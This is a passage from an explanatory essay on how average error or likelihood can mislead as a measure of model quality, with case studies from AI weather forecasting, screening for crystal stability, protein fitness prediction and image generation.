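The US weather agency, NOAA, launched its own learned models in December 2025, including a single-forecast model, AIGFS, and a 31-member ensemble. AIGFS is a version of GraphCast that NOAA (2025) fine-tuned partly on its own data. The release text in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports better forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks but worse forecasts of intensity. Smoothing would have this effect, since large-scale winds steer a cyclone while its intensity depends on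 much smaller features.

Smoothing matters more for regional models because their purpose is to show local detail. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) therefore combines the CRPS with a term for variation at different scales. But *Varda-single-1.0* (2026), a 1 km model over Switzerland, still uses a weighted squared error. Adding a scale term may not be the best alternative at this resolution. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) warns that losses of this kind can make the amount of detail more realistic while placing individual features less accurately. It proposes using wavelets, which are short, localised waves, to account for both scale and position in the loss.

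ECMWF has also made AIFS Single's forecasts somewhat less smooth. The second version represents the large-scale rising and sinking of air in the tropics more realistically, but Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that these improvements did not directly lead to better verification scores. They recommend checking physical diagnostics as well.

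## Average energy error in the search for new materials

Materials scientists also score models by their average error in predicting a number, here the energy of a crystal. But they use the prediction to decide whether the crystal is worth pursuing, and many candidates lie so close to the cutoff that a small error can change the decision.

Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2024), in *Matbench Discovery*, estimate that researchers have tested about 100,000 inorganic materials in the laboratory and simulated about 10 million. Simple chemical rules allow more than 10 billion combinations of four elements. The simulations mostly use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation that takes up to 45% of the computing time on one British supercomputer. A learned model is far faster, so researchers can use it to screen the candidates first, then run DFT, and later laboratory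 tests, on only the best ones.

### Formation energy and the convex hull

A compound's *formation energy* is its energy per atom relative to the pure elements it contains. A negative value means the compound has less energy than the separate elements, but may still break up into other compounds. Here are three imaginary compounds of elements A and B, with energies in meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom.

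| Compound | Formation energy | Competing mixture | Energy of mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | -180 | A and AB | -200 | +20 |
| AB | -400 | A₃B and AB₃ | -200 | -200 |
| AB₃ | -220 | AB and B | -200 | -20 |

Four atoms of A₃B can rearrange into two atoms of pure A, with an energy of 0, and two atoms of AB, at -400 meV each. The average is -200 meV per atom, which is 20 meV lower than the energy of A₃B, so A₃B is unstable despite its negative formation energy. On a graph of formation energy against the share of B, the *convex hull* is the line that connects the stable substances from below, here A, AB, AB₃ and B. The last column of the table gives each compound's *distance to the hull*, which is 20 meV for A₃B. A negative value means that the compound is stable by that margin.

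Formation energy is easier to learn than distance to the hull because it is a property of a single compound. The distance also depends on competing compounds, and it can change when someone discovers another of them. Developers therefore trained models to predict formation energy and reported the mean absolute error. This is a sensible score for someone who needs the energy itself, for example to estimate how much heat a reaction releases.

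### Small errors near the boundary

Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom, which gives a mean absolute error of about 24. The model will call A₃B stable if it underestimates the energy by more than 20 meV. The probability is

$$P(\text{error} < -20) = \Phi(-20/30) \approx 0.25 ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model is therefore wrong about this crystal one time in four. Now suppose a list of 10,000 candidates contains only 100 stable crystals.

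| Distance to the hull | Candidates | Chance of being called stable | Called stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 meV below | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| 20 meV above | 1,900 | 25% | 480 |
| 100 meV above | 8,000 | 0.04% | 3 |

Of the 558 crystals the model predicts to be stable, only 75 (13%) are. As in screening for a rare disease, false positives outnumber true positives. If the 1,900 crystals in the middle row were 60 meV above the hull instead of 20, the model would predict only 43 of them to be stable, and 62% of its positive predictions would be correct. The mean absolute error would be the same.

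Even the first list is useful, because a crystal on it is 13 times as likely to be stable as one picked at random. Real errors also don't follow a bell curve. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model with a mean absolute error of 18 meV and a root mean squared error of 67 meV. If the model's errors followed a bell curve, its root mean squared error would be about 23 meV, so most of its errors must be small and a few very large.

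### Good energies, poor stability predictions

*A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) tested seven models on 85,014 compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. Six models, including a simple baseline, used only the chemical formula. The seventh, CGCNN, also used the positions of the atoms. The researchers built a convex hull from each model's predicted energies and compared the result with DFT.

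Most of the formula-based models predicted formation energy about as accurately as DFT matches experiment, with errors of 100 to 200 meV. Their errors in distance to the hull were nearly as large, although the distances are much smaller. Formation energies in the database differ from their mean by 950 meV on average, compared with 120 meV for distances to the hull. Labeling every compound unstable would have been correct 60% of the time. Five of the six formula-based models classified stability correctly 58% to 65% of the time, and the best, Roost, did so 76% of the time.

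A harder test used oxides of lithium, manganese and one other metal, a family of interest for batteries. Bartel and colleagues removed all 267 such compounds, nine of them stable, from the training data and retrained the models. The formula-based models predicted formation energy better for these compounds than for the whole database, but none identified more than three of the nine stable ones. The model that identified three also misclassified 24 unstable compounds as stable. When the researchers expanded the list to 13,659 candidates, each model predicted that between 507 and 685 were stable, including only one or two of the nine. Some of the others may be undiscovered stable compounds, but the researchers thought it very unlikely that such a well-studied family had so many.

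DFT predicts stability better than its errors in formation energy suggest, because those errors tend to be similar for competing compounds. In the example above, suppose DFT puts AB 40 meV too high and A₃B 20 meV too high because it has the same error for every B atom. The mixture of A and AB is then also 20 meV too high, so A₃B is still 20 meV above the hull. If a learned model puts AB 40 meV too high and A₃B 20 meV too low, its average error is the same, but A₃B now appears to be 20 meV below the hull.

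The learned models' errors did partly cancel. When Bartel and colleagues replaced each model's errors with random ones of the same typical size, the error in distance to the hull rose for all seven, by 80% for Roost and 26% for CGCNN. CGCNN found five of the nine stable oxides with only six false positives, mainly because its errors were small to begin with (34 meV on average). But it needed atomic positions that DFT had already calculated, and a quick filter is meant to avoid those calculations.

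Training directly on distance to the hull didn't solve the problem. The formula-based models then called all 267 oxides unstable.

### Matbench Discovery

Riebesell and colleagues designed their benchmark, Matbench Discovery, to resemble a real search. Models could train on a 2022 release of the Materials Project, with about 154,000 crystals. The test set came from 257,487 crystals that another group had generated by swapping chemically similar elements in known crystals. That group had then used DFT to *relax* each crystal, that is, to let its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. After Riebesell and colleagues removed duplicates, overlaps with the training set and obvious errors, 215,488 crystals remained, of which 15.3% were on or below the Materials Project's hull. The models received only the unrelaxed versions, because producing the relaxed ones requires the DFT calculations that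 the models are meant to avoid.

The benchmark ranks models by F1, with stable crystals as the positive class. F1 combines what materials scientists call *precision* (positive predictive value) and *recall* (sensitivity). The leading class was *universal interatomic potentials*, which also learn the forces on atoms, so they can relax a crystal before predicting its energy. The six in the initial release scored from 0.57 to 0.82, and the other seven models from 0.33 to 0.57.

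The *discovery acceleration factor* is precision divided by the share of stable crystals in the test set. It measures how many times more likely a crystal chosen by the model is to be stable than one picked at random. The best model had a precision of 77% and a factor of 5.0, out of a possible 6.5. A laboratory would normally check only the most promising candidates. Of the 10,000 crystals that this model ranked as most stable, 97% were stable, which gives a factor of 6.3.

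The seven models with the highest F1 ranked in the same order by mean absolute error, but the two rankings differed further down. The table shows some of the differences, along with a baseline that predicts the average energy for the error column and labels materials "stable" at random for the other columns.

| Model | Mean absolute error (meV) | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 75 | 0.569 | 44% |
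| ALIGNN | 93 | 0.567 | 49% |
| CGCNN+P | 113 | 0.500 | 39% |
| Baseline | 124 | 0.185 | 15% |
| MEGNet | 130 | 0.510 | 45% |
| CGCNN | 138 | 0.507 | 44% |

CGCNN+P is a version of CGCNN that also trains on slightly distorted crystals, to prepare it for unrelaxed ones. This lowered its average error by 25 meV but also lowered its precision. The extra training moved many predictions closer to the hull, where a small error is enough to change whether a crystal is classified as stable. MEGNet and CGCNN had larger average errors than the baseline, yet the crystals they predicted to be stable were almost three times as likely to be stable as a randomly chosen crystal.

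The best model can also depend on how many crystals a laboratory can check. MACE had a lower average error than CHGNet and a higher F1 on the whole test set. But 85% of CHGNet's top 10,000 crystals were stable, compared with 80% of MACE's.

All these comparisons use a fixed hull from DFT. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that an error in formation energy then causes an equal error in distance to the hull, and systematic errors can't cancel. A fixed DFT hull suits a search in which DFT will check the candidates. Building the hull from the model's own energies, as Bartel and colleagues did, better tests a model that would replace DFT completely. Newer models seem to do well on that test too. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025) built hulls from the energies of two of them, ORB and UMA, and reports errors in distance to the hull of at most 8 meV.

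### The disagreement as errors shrink

Average errors have since fallen sharply, helped by larger training sets such as OMat24, which has 118 million structures. The table shows selected models from the Matbench Discovery leaderboard of 25 November 2026.

| Model | Mean absolute error (meV) | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 17 | 0.935 | 93% |
| GRACE-2L-OAM-L | 22 | 0.883 | 89% |
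| ORB v3 | 24 | 0.905 | 90% |
| MatterSim v1 5M | 24 | 0.862 | 90% |
| ORB v2 MPA | 28 | 0.880 | 92% |

Average error and F1 now largely agree on which models are best. The twelve listed models with average errors of 19 meV or less also have the twelve highest F1 scores. The two metrics still disagree on some lower-ranked models. For example, ORB v3 has a larger average error than GRACE-2L-OAM-L but is better at identifying stable crystals. It also has a larger root mean squared error (78 compared with 68), so its average probably includes more very large errors, which do little harm when the crystals are far above the hull.

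Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, also found close agreement between energy and stability rankings. They tested fourteen models on 1.45 million metal alloys from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on. Once they had excluded faulty reference energies for some pure elements, ranking the twelve main models by stability instead of energy moved a model by less than one place on average. CHGNet came last on both rankings, and more than two thirds of the alloys it predicted to be stable were not. Hart and Pursley also found that DFT databases differ from each other by 6 to 8 meV on a typical alloy and by 16 to 30 meV on average. The best models' errors are now within that range, so small differences between these models may only reflect which database each one resembles.

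The mismatch is still large where competing structures have nearly equal energies. *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on compounds of selenium and tellurium whose competing forms often differ by only a few meV. M3GNet, GRACE and MACE had similar average errors of 49, 52 and 53 meV, but they identified the lowest point of the hull in 23%, 45% and 41% of the chemical systems. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/22, so there were probably only 22 systems, but the difference between 5 and 10 correct identifications is still considerable.

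A better average can also lead to a worse choice of model. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, Sevi and Laulainen (2026) measured the share of DFT calculations a model saves while still finding 95% of the crystals on or near the hull. For each of 15 chemical systems, they chose whichever of three models ranked pairs of crystals most accurately by formation energy. This saved 3.7 percentage points less than using the best single model throughout, even though they knew each model's accuracy exactly. Pairwise accuracy gives equal weight to every pair, including pairs too far above the hull to pursue. When the models ranked crystals by predicted distance to the hull instead, choosing by accuracy saved 4.1 points more than the best single model. This gain depended on already knowing the accuracies, because estimating them from ten DFT calculations per system used more calculations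 than the choice saved.

### What the hull leaves out

Distance to the hull is itself a proxy for the real target, a material that someone can make and use. The hull describes crystals at absolute zero, with every atom in its assigned place. At furnace temperatures, different elements may swap places at random, producing a disordered material instead of the predicted one. Alampara and colleagues add that synthesis depends on which starting materials are available and whether a reaction can turn them into the product.

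The benchmark's hull is also incomplete. Of the roughly 33,000 test crystals on or below the Materials Project's hull, only about 20,000 are still stable when the test crystals are added to the hull. Riebesell and colleagues accepted this because a real search can only use the compounds known at the time.

A model that identifies stable crystals may fail at other tasks. The leaderboard now ranks models by a combined score, with 50% of the weight on F1, 40% on predictions of heat conduction and 10% on the accuracy of the relaxed structures. The model eqV2 M has an F1 of 0.917 but ranks 42nd, mainly because of large errors in predicting heat conduction.

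In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases placed on or very near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. Six compounds formed a structure that at least one database had predicted to be stable, and the researchers count three of them as new. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into mixtures of other substances. The rest formed other structures or gave unclear results.

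The databases gave conflicting energies for some of these compounds. One placed Ti₂Pt₈Si 5 meV below the hull and another 90 meV above it. The researchers also used only one synthesis method, so some of the failed compounds might form under other conditions.

Disorder can make it hard to agree on what counts as a success. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Szymanski and colleagues reported making 41 new compounds from 58 predictions. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new, since about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Szymanski and colleagues later revised the count to 36 of 57, including partly disordered versions, and clarified that by "new" they meant new to their prediction system.

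Predictions from the hull can be much more reliable within a well-understood family of compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and colleagues that considered only compounds of three elements in equal parts with 18 outer electrons per formula unit. Gautier's group tried to make 16 compounds that they had predicted to be stable, and 15 formed in the predicted structure.

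## Likelihood as a measure of protein fitness

Protein engineers, like materials scientists, have far more candidates than they can test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position can hold any of 20 kinds. The number of possible chains of 64 amino acids exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The materials models learned from calculated energies, but protein language models usually learn only from natural sequences, without data on how well the proteins work. Biologists still use the likelihood these models assign to a sequence to predict which mutations are harmful.

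### How a model scores a mutation

A protein language model treats each amino acid as a word. Some models learn to predict the next amino acid in the chain, while others, such as Meta's ESM2, learn to fill in hidden ones. Both kinds minimize the negative log-likelihood during training, as text models do, which brings the model's distribution closer to that of the training sequences.

Biologists call the natural version of a protein the *wild type*. To score a mutation, they compare the two versions:

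$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{mutant}) - \log p(\text{wild type}) .$$

With a model like ESM2, researchers usually hide the mutated position and compare the probabilities of the two amino acids there. Suppose the model gives the natural amino acid a probability of 0.40, a second one 0.20 and a third one 0.01. The score is ln(0.20/0.40) = -0.7 for changing to the second and ln(0.01/0.40) = -3.7 for changing to the third, so the model ranks the third as more harmful. For a mutant with several changes, researchers commonly add the scores. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025) point out in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* that the sum can't account for changes that are harmless separately but harmful together.

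### Deep mutational scanning and ProteinGym

A protein's *fitness* is how well it performs its function in an organism. It depends on properties such as whether the protein folds correctly, stays stable and binds to the right molecules. Biologists measure the effects of mutations with *deep mutational scanning*. They make thousands of mutated versions of one protein and score each one with the same laboratory test, such as checking whether cells that depend on the protein still grow.

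Notin, Kollasch and colleagues (2023) collected many of these experiments in *ProteinGym*, now the standard benchmark. Its main part covers 217 experiments and about 2.4 million mutants with substituted amino acids. A separate part contains 63,000 substitutions in human genes that experts have classified as harmful or benign. For each laboratory experiment, the benchmark reports the Spearman correlation between a model's scores and the measurements. It averages these correlations within each of five categories (activity, binding, expression, stability and the fitness of the whole organism) and then across the categories, so that the many stability experiments don't dominate.

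A rank correlation suits experiments whose measurements are not proportional to fitness. But it gives equal weight to the whole list, while an engineer mostly wants the best few mutants. ProteinGym therefore also reports nDCG (the search score discussed earlier) and the share of the top 10% of mutants that a model finds.

### Why biologists trusted likelihood

The score relies on the effects of natural selection. If a mutation breaks a protein, organisms that carry it tend to die out, so the mutated sequence should be rare in databases.

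A result from population genetics makes this more precise. Sella and Hirsh showed in 2005 that, in several simple models of evolution, the probability of finding a sequence $x$ eventually settles at

$$p^{\infty}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\beta f(x)} ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the logarithm of fitness, β is a positive constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes $Z$:

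$$\log p^{\infty}(\text{mutant}) - \log p^{\infty}(\text{wild type}) = \beta\,[f(\text{mutant}) - f(\text{wild type})] .$$

If a language model learned this distribution, its score would be exactly proportional to the change in log fitness.

Likelihood also worked in practice as a measure of fitness. *ProGen2* (Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues, 2022) describes the early progress. EVMutation (2017) modelled pairs of positions that tend to change together in related proteins. DeepSequence (2018) and EVE (2021) used neural networks to capture more complex patterns, and each improved on earlier predictions. These models had to be trained separately for each protein family, but ESM-1v (2021), a single model trained on many families, came close to their accuracy. Another language model, further trained on enzymes called lysozymes, generated new lysozymes that worked, some about as well as the natural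 one from hen egg white. Hie and colleagues later used a group of protein models to make antibodies bind more tightly to their targets, without specifying the targets to the models.

Each step had used a more flexible model or more data, so researchers had reason to expect that a better fit to natural sequences would keep improving the predictions.

### Ancestry and fitness

*Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) questioned this expectation. The formula above describes sequences that have evolved for so long that their starting point no longer affects them. Real sequences have common ancestors, often recent ones. Two closely related species may have the same version of a protein because they inherited it, even if many other versions would work equally well.

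Databases also add bias, because biologists have sequenced some species much more than others. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*, found that a protein's species explained 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after accounting for protein type.

Weinstein and colleagues prove that even unlimited sequence data cannot, without other information, separate ancestry from fitness. Two sequences that resemble each other and differ from a third may be close relatives, or they may both be near a peak of fitness. The proof assumes that the order in which the sequences are listed carries no information, which is reasonable since they all come from the present day. By a theorem of de Finetti, an infinite collection of this kind looks exactly like independent draws from some distribution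 $p_0$. If log fitness were instead $\log p_0(x)/\beta$, evolution with no effect of ancestry would produce the same data. Fitness is therefore *not identifiable* from sequences alone, though laboratory measurements or further assumptions about how fitness works could still distinguish the two explanations.

### Why a worse fit can give better predictions

A model that can't reproduce the data exactly may leave out some of the effects of ancestry. Weinstein and colleagues give the example of two harmless mutations, where the second happened to arise in a lineage that already had the first, so no living species has the second alone. Suppose 60% of sequences have the first mutation and 30% have the second. A simple model that treats the two positions as independent captures only those two percentages.

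| Version of the protein | Share in nature | Simple model | Share if only fitness mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| First only | 30% | 42% | 25% |
| Both | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| Second only | 0% | 12% | 25% |

A model that matches nature perfectly gives the last version a probability of zero, and so a score of minus infinity, even though the protein would work well. The simple model gives it a probability of 12% (0.4 × 0.3). The simple model fits the data worse, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.28 compared with 1.09 for the perfect model. But its KL divergence from the distribution in the last column is 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the perfect model.

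The simple model does better here because it correctly assumes that the two mutations act independently. If the second mutation were deadly without the first, natural sequences could still occur in the same proportions, but the simple model would be wrong to allow the second mutation by itself. Sequences alone therefore can't establish whether the mutations act independently.

Weinstein and colleagues prove that a misfit of this kind helps for certain families of models, provided the family can describe fitness more closely than it can describe the data. Neural networks don't necessarily meet these conditions, so they also tested some existing models on real proteins. Because nobody knows the true distribution of natural sequences, they used a very flexible statistical model to estimate a range of plausible distributions and checked how well these would predict fitness.

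The table shows how often an existing model predicted fitness significantly better or worse than the estimated true distribution. The laboratory column covers 37 experiments, and the disease column covers 97 human genes.

| Model | Laboratory: better / worse | Disease: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent positions | 35 / 0 | 31 / 5 |
| EVE | 35 / 1 | 46 / 4 |
| WaveNet | 36 / 0 | not tested |

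The laboratory results are strong. The disease results agree with them but were inconclusive for about half the genes or more, probably because most genes have only a handful of classified mutations. In another test, making a neural network gradually more flexible improved its fit to the sequences but usually worsened its fitness predictions. The original network predicted fitness better than the estimated true distribution in 28 of the 37 experiments and worse in 6.

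All these models were trained on one protein family at a time. Weinstein and colleagues saw no reason why the problem would not also affect large models trained on many families, but had not tested any.

### ProGen2 and the effect of size

Nijkamp, Weinstein and colleagues soon had evidence from larger models, having trained ProGen2 in several sizes to predict the next amino acid. The table compares *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-likelihood, with the average Spearman correlation on experiments that mostly changed one or two amino acids. Guessing at random among the 20 amino acids would give a perplexity of 20.

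| Parameters | Perplexity on unseen proteins | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12.9 | 0.456 |
| 764 million | 11.2 | 0.505 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.1 | 0.485 |
| 6.4 billion | 9.9 | 0.476 |

The two figures in the 764-million-parameter row come from different versions of the model at that size. Even so, perplexity kept improving with size, while fitness prediction peaked and then declined. If the developers had chosen a model by its loss, they would have picked the largest, which predicted fitness less accurately than one with about an eighth as many parameters.

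Larger models did better on some mutants further from any natural protein. On GB1, a protein with few known relatives, the average score of the 100 variants the model ranked highest rose from 0.01 with the smallest version to 0.85 with the largest. For a green fluorescent protein, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.84. But for the enzyme chorismate mutase, the AUC peaked at 0.72 with 764 million parameters and fell to 0.64 with 6.4 billion. Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that small models describe rare kinds of sequence especially badly, so extra capacity may help more with those sequences.

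Adding data doesn't reliably help either. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) compared 14 versions of a model, each trained on a different yearly release of the same database, from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation with fitness went up and down, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. The correlation improved more steadily for proteins with many known relatives.

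### The best likelihood is a moderate one

In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why protein language models get worse at predicting fitness beyond a certain size. They compared six sizes of ESM2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 ProteinGym experiments with 486,932 single substitutions. The 650-million-parameter model predicted fitness better than the 3-billion and 15-billion-parameter models.

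For each experiment, the study compared the accuracy of the predictions with the likelihood that the model gave the wild type. Accuracy was highest when the negative log-likelihood was about 1.2 per amino acid, a typical probability of $e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.3. Near this value, all sizes of ESM2 did about equally well. Larger models give most proteins a higher likelihood, which puts some of them above the range where predictions are most accurate. Most of the other general models in the study followed the same curve, including some that also use the protein's three-dimensional structure.

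PTEN, a protein whose mutations can contribute to cancer, shows how large the effect can be. Researchers measured how PTEN mutations affect the growth of yeast cells in one experiment and the protein's stability in another. In each experiment, about 20% of the mutations were harmful. Likelihoods from the ESM2 version with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with growth and 0.46 with stability. For the smallest and largest versions, the correlations were below 0.3 in both experiments.

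Both extremes lose the contrast between positions. Suppose a protein has one position where almost any change is harmful and another where most changes are harmless. The table shows the scores from three imaginary models, each of which divides the remaining probability equally among the other 19 amino acids.

| Model | Probability of the natural amino acid (sensitive / tolerant position) | Score of a mutation (sensitive / tolerant position) |
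|---|---|---|
| Has learned nothing | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0 / 0 |
| Moderate | 0.80 / 0.20 | -4.3 / -1.6 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 / 0.99 | -7.5 / -7.5 |

The problem with the overconfident model is that it gives both positions the same score. Its large negative scores would do no harm in themselves, since Spearman's correlation uses only their order. The largest ESM2 gave nearly every natural amino acid in PTEN a probability close to one, much as if it had memorised the protein, while the smallest gave very few of them a high probability.

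Hou and colleagues also distinguished a model's ability to recognise sensitive positions from its ability to tell which of the 19 possible substitutions at a position is worst. Only the first ability declined at high likelihoods. The second was weak throughout, and no model they checked had an average correlation above 0.3. Most of the accuracy of current models therefore comes from identifying sensitive positions.

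The likelihood of a wild type can also depend on chance. Five copies of ESM-1v differ only in the random numbers used in training. For the protein Mafg, one copy gave a negative log-likelihood of 1.1 and another gave 2.3, although the protein's fitness is the same. For about 10% of the proteins, the copies differed by more than 0.5.

Hou and colleagues found that the likelihoods ESM2 gives to whole proteins had little or no correlation with those from models trained on each protein's own relatives. ESM2's likelihood may therefore be a poor estimate of the natural distribution as well as of fitness. This is a reason to doubt that large models get worse at predicting fitness simply because they learn the distribution of natural sequences too well, as Weinstein and colleagues' argument would suggest. Both explanations can be partly right, since ancestry can distort the data and a large model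 can add its own errors. In either case, a lower training loss does not guarantee better predictions.

Viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data, are an exception to this decline, and larger models still do better on them. Hou and colleagues explain that even large models give these proteins likelihoods that are still below the best range.

### Keeping the likelihood but correcting it

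Gordon and colleagues had found the same curve a year earlier, across all 217 ProteinGym experiments, and used it to decide when to train a model further. For each protein, they fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter ESM2 on the 1,000 most similar natural sequences, without laboratory data. This raises the likelihood of the wild type, so it should improve predictions for proteins whose likelihood is below the best range and worsen them for proteins above it.

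| Proteins that received fine-tuning | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.419 |
| Only those with a log-likelihood below -1.4 | 0.443 |
| All | 0.377 |

The researchers changed the likelihood instead of just observing it, so this is better evidence of a causal link than the curve alone. However, they chose the cutoff of -1.4 from 11 values based on results on the same benchmark, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new proteins. The average also hides differences between properties. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.52 for stability but only 0.33 for binding.

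*From Likelihood to Fitness* (Pugh, Nuñez-Valencia and colleagues, 2025) introduces another correction, Likelihood-Fitness Bridging, which averages the model's scores across related sequences that are probably under similar selection. Accidents of ancestry that affect only one sequence then tend to cancel out, while a mutation that is harmful in all of them keeps its low score. The method worked best with relatives that share at least 30% of their amino acids with the protein.

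The method needs no retraining and little extra computation. It improved predictions on both laboratory and clinical data, and made the largest models the most accurate. This suggests that large models contain useful information about fitness that the ordinary score does not capture. The result supports the view that ancestry distorts likelihood, but not the conclusion that developers should stick to smaller models.

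Hou and colleagues recommend a simple check before using a general model on a protein, which is to compare the model's probabilities with how often each amino acid occurs at each position in the protein's relatives. If the two sets of log-probabilities correlate below about 0.5, the model's predictions for that protein are less likely to be reliable. The frequencies alone also predict fitness, with an average correlation of about 0.36.

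Models can also take related proteins directly as input. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) describes PoET-2, which reads related proteins alongside the one it is scoring, and argues that this makes models with billions of parameters unnecessary. *Evolutionary Profiles for Protein Fitness Prediction* (2025) combines a language model with information from a protein's relatives and its structure. The combined model matched or approached the best ProteinGym results with 0.15% of the training data used by some larger models. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026), however, reports highly accurate predictions from sequences alone, after training several ESM models to learn from one another. Poor predictions from a single score from one model therefore don't necessarily mean that the sequence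 data lack the needed information.

### Training on laboratory measurements

The most direct remedy is to measure some mutants and train on the results. Spinner and colleagues used the language model to turn each sequence into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple linear model to predict the measurements from these numbers. The best average correlation was 0.38 from likelihood alone, 0.52 after training on 10% of the measurements for each protein, and about 0.675 after training on 80%.

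These figures would probably be lower for a protein region that nobody has studied. With random splits, the same position can appear in both the training and the test data, so a model can learn that changes there are harmful without learning what makes them harmful. When whole positions were kept out of training, the correlations for a basic method that used no language model fell from high to nearly zero.

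*Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models. The best average correlation was 0.597 without training on any measurements, 0.686 after training on 5% of them, and 0.825 after training on 50%. The paper suggests that the model's internal representation of a mutation holds many kinds of information, which the likelihood score combines in one fixed way that may not suit the property being measured. A few measurements are enough to find a better combination. This explanation also fits the results of Pugh and colleagues.

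Developers can also change the likelihood itself. Hawkins-Hooker, Kmec and colleagues fine-tune models with ranking-based losses in *Likelihood-based fine-tuning of protein language models for few-shot fitness prediction and design*. If mutant A works better than mutant B in the laboratory, these losses penalise the model for giving B the higher score. The training objective then matches how biologists use the score. According to *A System One Approach to General Protein Evolution* (2026), ProteinDPO does something similar for stability, with a method chatbot developers use to train on people's preferences between answers.

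Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements can also improve predictions for proteins that have none. In *Fine-Tuning Protein Language Models with Deep Mutational Scanning Improves Variant Effect Prediction*, Lafita and colleagues trained on data from some proteins and found consistent improvements in predicting variant effects in other proteins and clinical classifications.

Laboratory data also seem to change the effect of model size. Hou and colleagues note that the versions of ProGen3 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters predicted fitness from likelihood alone better than those with 10 billion and 46 billion. After fine-tuning on laboratory measurements, larger versions tended to do better. ProGen3's developers also report that larger models can generate a wider range of proteins. The training loss suits generation better than it suits fitness prediction, because a designer who wants new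 proteins that resemble natural ones needs a model of the full variety of natural proteins.

### Where likelihood is still the best choice

Many proteins have no measurements to train on. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar mutation in a patient with a rare genetic disease can't wait for a laboratory to test thousands of variants. Notin and colleagues think such cases require predictions made without measurements. They recommend training on measurements when engineers want to improve several properties at once, or a property that evolution did not favour. For example, an industrial enzyme may have to work at a temperature that would kill its natural host, and natural sequences provide little information about how to achieve that.

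Likelihood also remains the standard way to test new protein models. *ProtLingo* (September 2026) and *recAMPLIFY* (October 2026) both evaluate their models on ProteinGym without training on its measurements. They also test the models on other tasks, including some that involve training on laboratory data or predicting which parts of a protein touch each other. *A System One Approach to General Protein Evolution*, from November, uses the likelihood score both as a baseline and as one of several inputs to a system that chooses mutations.

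## Likelihood for judging images and detecting anomalies

Many image models, like protein language models, learn by maximising the likelihood of their training examples. This suits compression, where a higher likelihood means a smaller file. Researchers have also used likelihood to decide which model makes the best pictures, and to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. But likelihood is a poor measure of picture quality, and it can be worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images.

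### Ruined pictures for 4.6 nats

Theis and colleagues give a simple argument against judging pictures by likelihood. Take a good image model with density $g(x)$ and build a second model that outputs white noise, with density $n(x)$, 99% of the time:

$$\log\left[0.01\,g(x) + 0.99\,n(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log\left[0.01\,g(x)\right] = \log g(x) - \log 100 .$$

Replacing 99 of every 100 images a model generates with noise lowers its log-likelihood by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands of nats. A model that leads another by 2,000 nats would still lead by at least 1,995 after the change. Papers usually report bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image, 3,072 here. On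 that scale the noise adds at most about 0.002.

A model can also make convincing pictures but have a poor likelihood, for example if it stores its training images and replays them with imperceptible noise, which gives new images almost no density. If this model replaces the white noise in the mixture, 99% of the pictures look real, and the log-likelihood again drops by no more than 4.6 nats.

The noisy mixture would still be useful for some tasks, such as filling in the missing part of a photograph. If the good model gives the photograph a log density 1,000 nats higher than the noise model does, the good model almost entirely determines what is filled in, despite the 99-to-1 weighting. Likelihood therefore helps in judging an image model for some uses, but not in judging how its pictures look.

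Judging a model by looking at its pictures favours models that copy their training images. To rule out copying, researchers often show each generated picture beside the most similar training image. But in an example by Theis and colleagues, shifting a photograph by two pixels made a different training image the closest match.

### Parzen-window estimates

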